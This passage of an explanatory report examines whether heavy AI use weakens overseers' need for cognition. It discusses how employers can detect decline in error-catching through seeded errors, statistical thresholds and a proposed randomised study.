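*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying need for cognition under heavy AI use. It reports a 2025 survey of 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI more used it more (a standardised coefficient of .64, on a scale similar to a correlation). Students who used it more reported less reflection (−.66), less critical thinking (−.41) and less need for understanding (−.21), a close relative of need for cognition. Experience with AI did not seem to protect students from this pattern.

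Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which using AI weakens the habit of thinking, which leads to more AI use. Some theory supports this idea. In *A Theoretical Framework for the Development of Need for Cognition*, Aerts, Lavrijsen and colleagues (2024) propose that young people come to enjoy thinking by making an effort and succeeding. If so, a tool that removes the effort might weaken the trait.

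But the survey measured everything only once, so it can't show whether AI changed anyone. For example, 50 of 100 students who like thinking might use AI daily, compared with 70 of 100 who don't like thinking and are glad to avoid the work. Daily users would then be less likely than other students to like thinking, even if AI had changed nobody.

| | Use AI daily | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| Like thinking | 50 | 50 |
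| Don't like thinking | 70 | 30 |

Among the daily users, 58% dislike thinking, compared with 38% of the others. The correlation between liking to think and using AI is −.20, almost the same as the survey's figure for need for understanding, even though no student has changed since before AI existed.

Shaw and Nave's first experiment provides direct evidence that people sort themselves in this way. Participants high in need for cognition opened the chatbot less often, and a few minutes of using it could hardly have created the trait. Choudhuri and colleagues accept that their data show only associations. Their findings would justify measuring the same students again a year later, but they give an employer no reason to assume that overseers' need for cognition will decline.

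### What instability does to a hiring test

Suppose that an overseer's present score on a trait correlates at .30 with the errors they catch, and that only the present level of the trait matters. An old score then predicts performance only as far as it predicts the present one:

validity of the old score = validity of a current score × correlation between old and current scores

If that correlation has fallen to .60, the validity of the old score is .30 × .60, or .18. The insurer's gain from hiring the top 20 of 200 applicants would fall from 7.9 percentage points to 4.7.

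This estimate is too pessimistic if .60 is an ordinary retest correlation, because measurement error has lowered both that correlation and the validity of .30, and the formula counts it twice. If the test has a reliability of .80, the correlation between the trait's earlier and later levels is .60 ÷ .80, or .75. The validity then falls to about .23 and the gain to 5.9 points.

A person's past level of a trait may matter as well as their present level. Somebody who enjoyed thinking when hired may have spent the first year learning the ways claims can be wrong, and will keep that knowledge after the enthusiasm fades. But the link between trait and performance could weaken even if nobody's trait changes. Psychologists have found that on simple, repetitive tasks, general ability matters most to beginners and less once everyone has practised.

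After a year or so, the employer has a record of the errors each overseer has caught, which is better than any of these estimates.

### Retesting overseers in post

To notice a decline, the employer needs to know how good each overseer was at the start. It can plant errors in live work from the first months onward, keeping the same mix of easy and hard ones in every period. If the errors became harder, an overseer whose skill had not changed would appear to decline, and if the overseer had seen them before, a real decline would be hidden.

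The AI will change as well. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) argues that researchers can show a change in people's own ability only if they regularly test them without AI or with a fixed version of it. An employer can save a set of outputs from the original model and include some in each round of testing, so that a new model's subtler errors are not mistaken for a decline in the overseer's ability. It can also have overseers handle some cases without seeing the AI's answer, and compare their results with settled cases.

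Working without AI gives overseers practice as well as testing them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that overseers lose their competence because the AI now does the work that used to maintain it, and that they need regular work without AI, as pilots need to fly without the autopilot. This is plausible for a lawyer who reviews contracts and never drafts one, but less convincing for an overseer who works out each answer before looking at the AI's, since careful checking is also practice. No experiment shows how much unaided work is enough, or whether it improves error detection. An employer could reasonably try one day a fortnight and check whether the overseers who get it maintain their scores better than those who don't.

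Rotation provides more practice. Every few months, an insurer could switch its officers between checking the AI's recommendations and settling claims themselves, which would also break up long runs of correct outputs. While away from checking, however, overseers may forget what they have learned about where a particular AI tends to fail.

When an overseer's hit rate falls, the employer has to decide whether the drop is real. If the true rate has stayed at *p* and each period contains *n* seeded errors, chance alone will seldom produce a drop larger than:

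1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

| Seeded errors in each period | Drop needed at a hit rate of 70% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 28 points |
| 50 | 18 points |
| 100 | 13 points |
| 400 | 6 points |

The check is more sensitive when it compares the latest period with all earlier periods combined. With 100 new errors and 300 earlier ones, it can pick up a drop of about 10 points. Combining the earlier periods also avoids comparing people with their best period, which would make almost anyone appear to decline.

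Even so, an insurer that checks 20 overseers twice a year makes 40 comparisons, and about one of them will fall below the line by chance. A sensible rule is to retest an overseer with new errors after a first drop, and to call the drop real only if the overseer is still below the line.

The employer should also check for false alarms, which are correct outputs that the overseer rejects. Suppose an overseer used to catch 80% of errors while rejecting 5% of correct outputs, and now catches 70% while rejecting 2.5%. Sensitivity (d′) is 2.5 in both periods, so the overseer can still tell errors from correct outputs as well as before but has become more willing to accept outputs. The remedy is to explain the consequences of missed errors again. If sensitivity had fallen, the remedy would be practice, training, or less work per day.

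If one overseer faces 100 errors in each period, a drop of 6 points, the size of the one in Poland, would be too small to detect. A team of 20 would face 2,000 errors per period, enough to detect an average drop of about 3 points if the items are equally hard each time. Employers will therefore notice gradual decline mainly in the whole team's results.

Repeating the trait questionnaires is much less useful. With a reliability of .80, a person's score has to fall by about 1.2 standard deviations before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and overseers can fake their answers just as applicants can. An employer who still wants to follow the team's average should first find out how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019) estimated this variation for their 50-year study of personality, *Sixteen going on sixty-six*, by giving the questionnaire to a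 separate group twice within a short time.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers would need to measure the traits and skills of several hundred new employees before they start, then randomly assign them to do the same kind of work with AI, without AI, or with AI except on regular unaided days. Every six months for two years, all the employees would retake the trait measures, handle some cases without AI, and check a standard mix of right and wrong AI outputs.

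The group without AI is essential because people's traits and skills change anyway. If need for cognition fell further in the AI group than in the group without AI, AI would be the cause. Suppose instead that the two groups' averages stayed similar, but hiring scores were worse at predicting how many errors people caught in the AI group. AI would then have changed either how people rank on the trait or the link between the trait and performance, and the repeated trait measures would show which.

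Such a study would need about 400 people in each group to detect an effect on skill as small as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, and nearly 1,000 in each to tell a validity of .30 in one group from .18 in another. Few employers have that many overseers, so several would have to take part. Organisations rarely introduce AI everywhere at once, so a cheaper version could choose at random which teams get it first.

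Existing surveys could provide a partial answer sooner. The Dutch LISS panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, measures need for cognition in its *Personality* questionnaire. Researchers could ask its members about their AI use and see whether need for cognition changed more in those who took up AI than in others who started with the same score. People would still have chosen whether to use AI, but their earlier scores would show whether they disliked thinking before they began.
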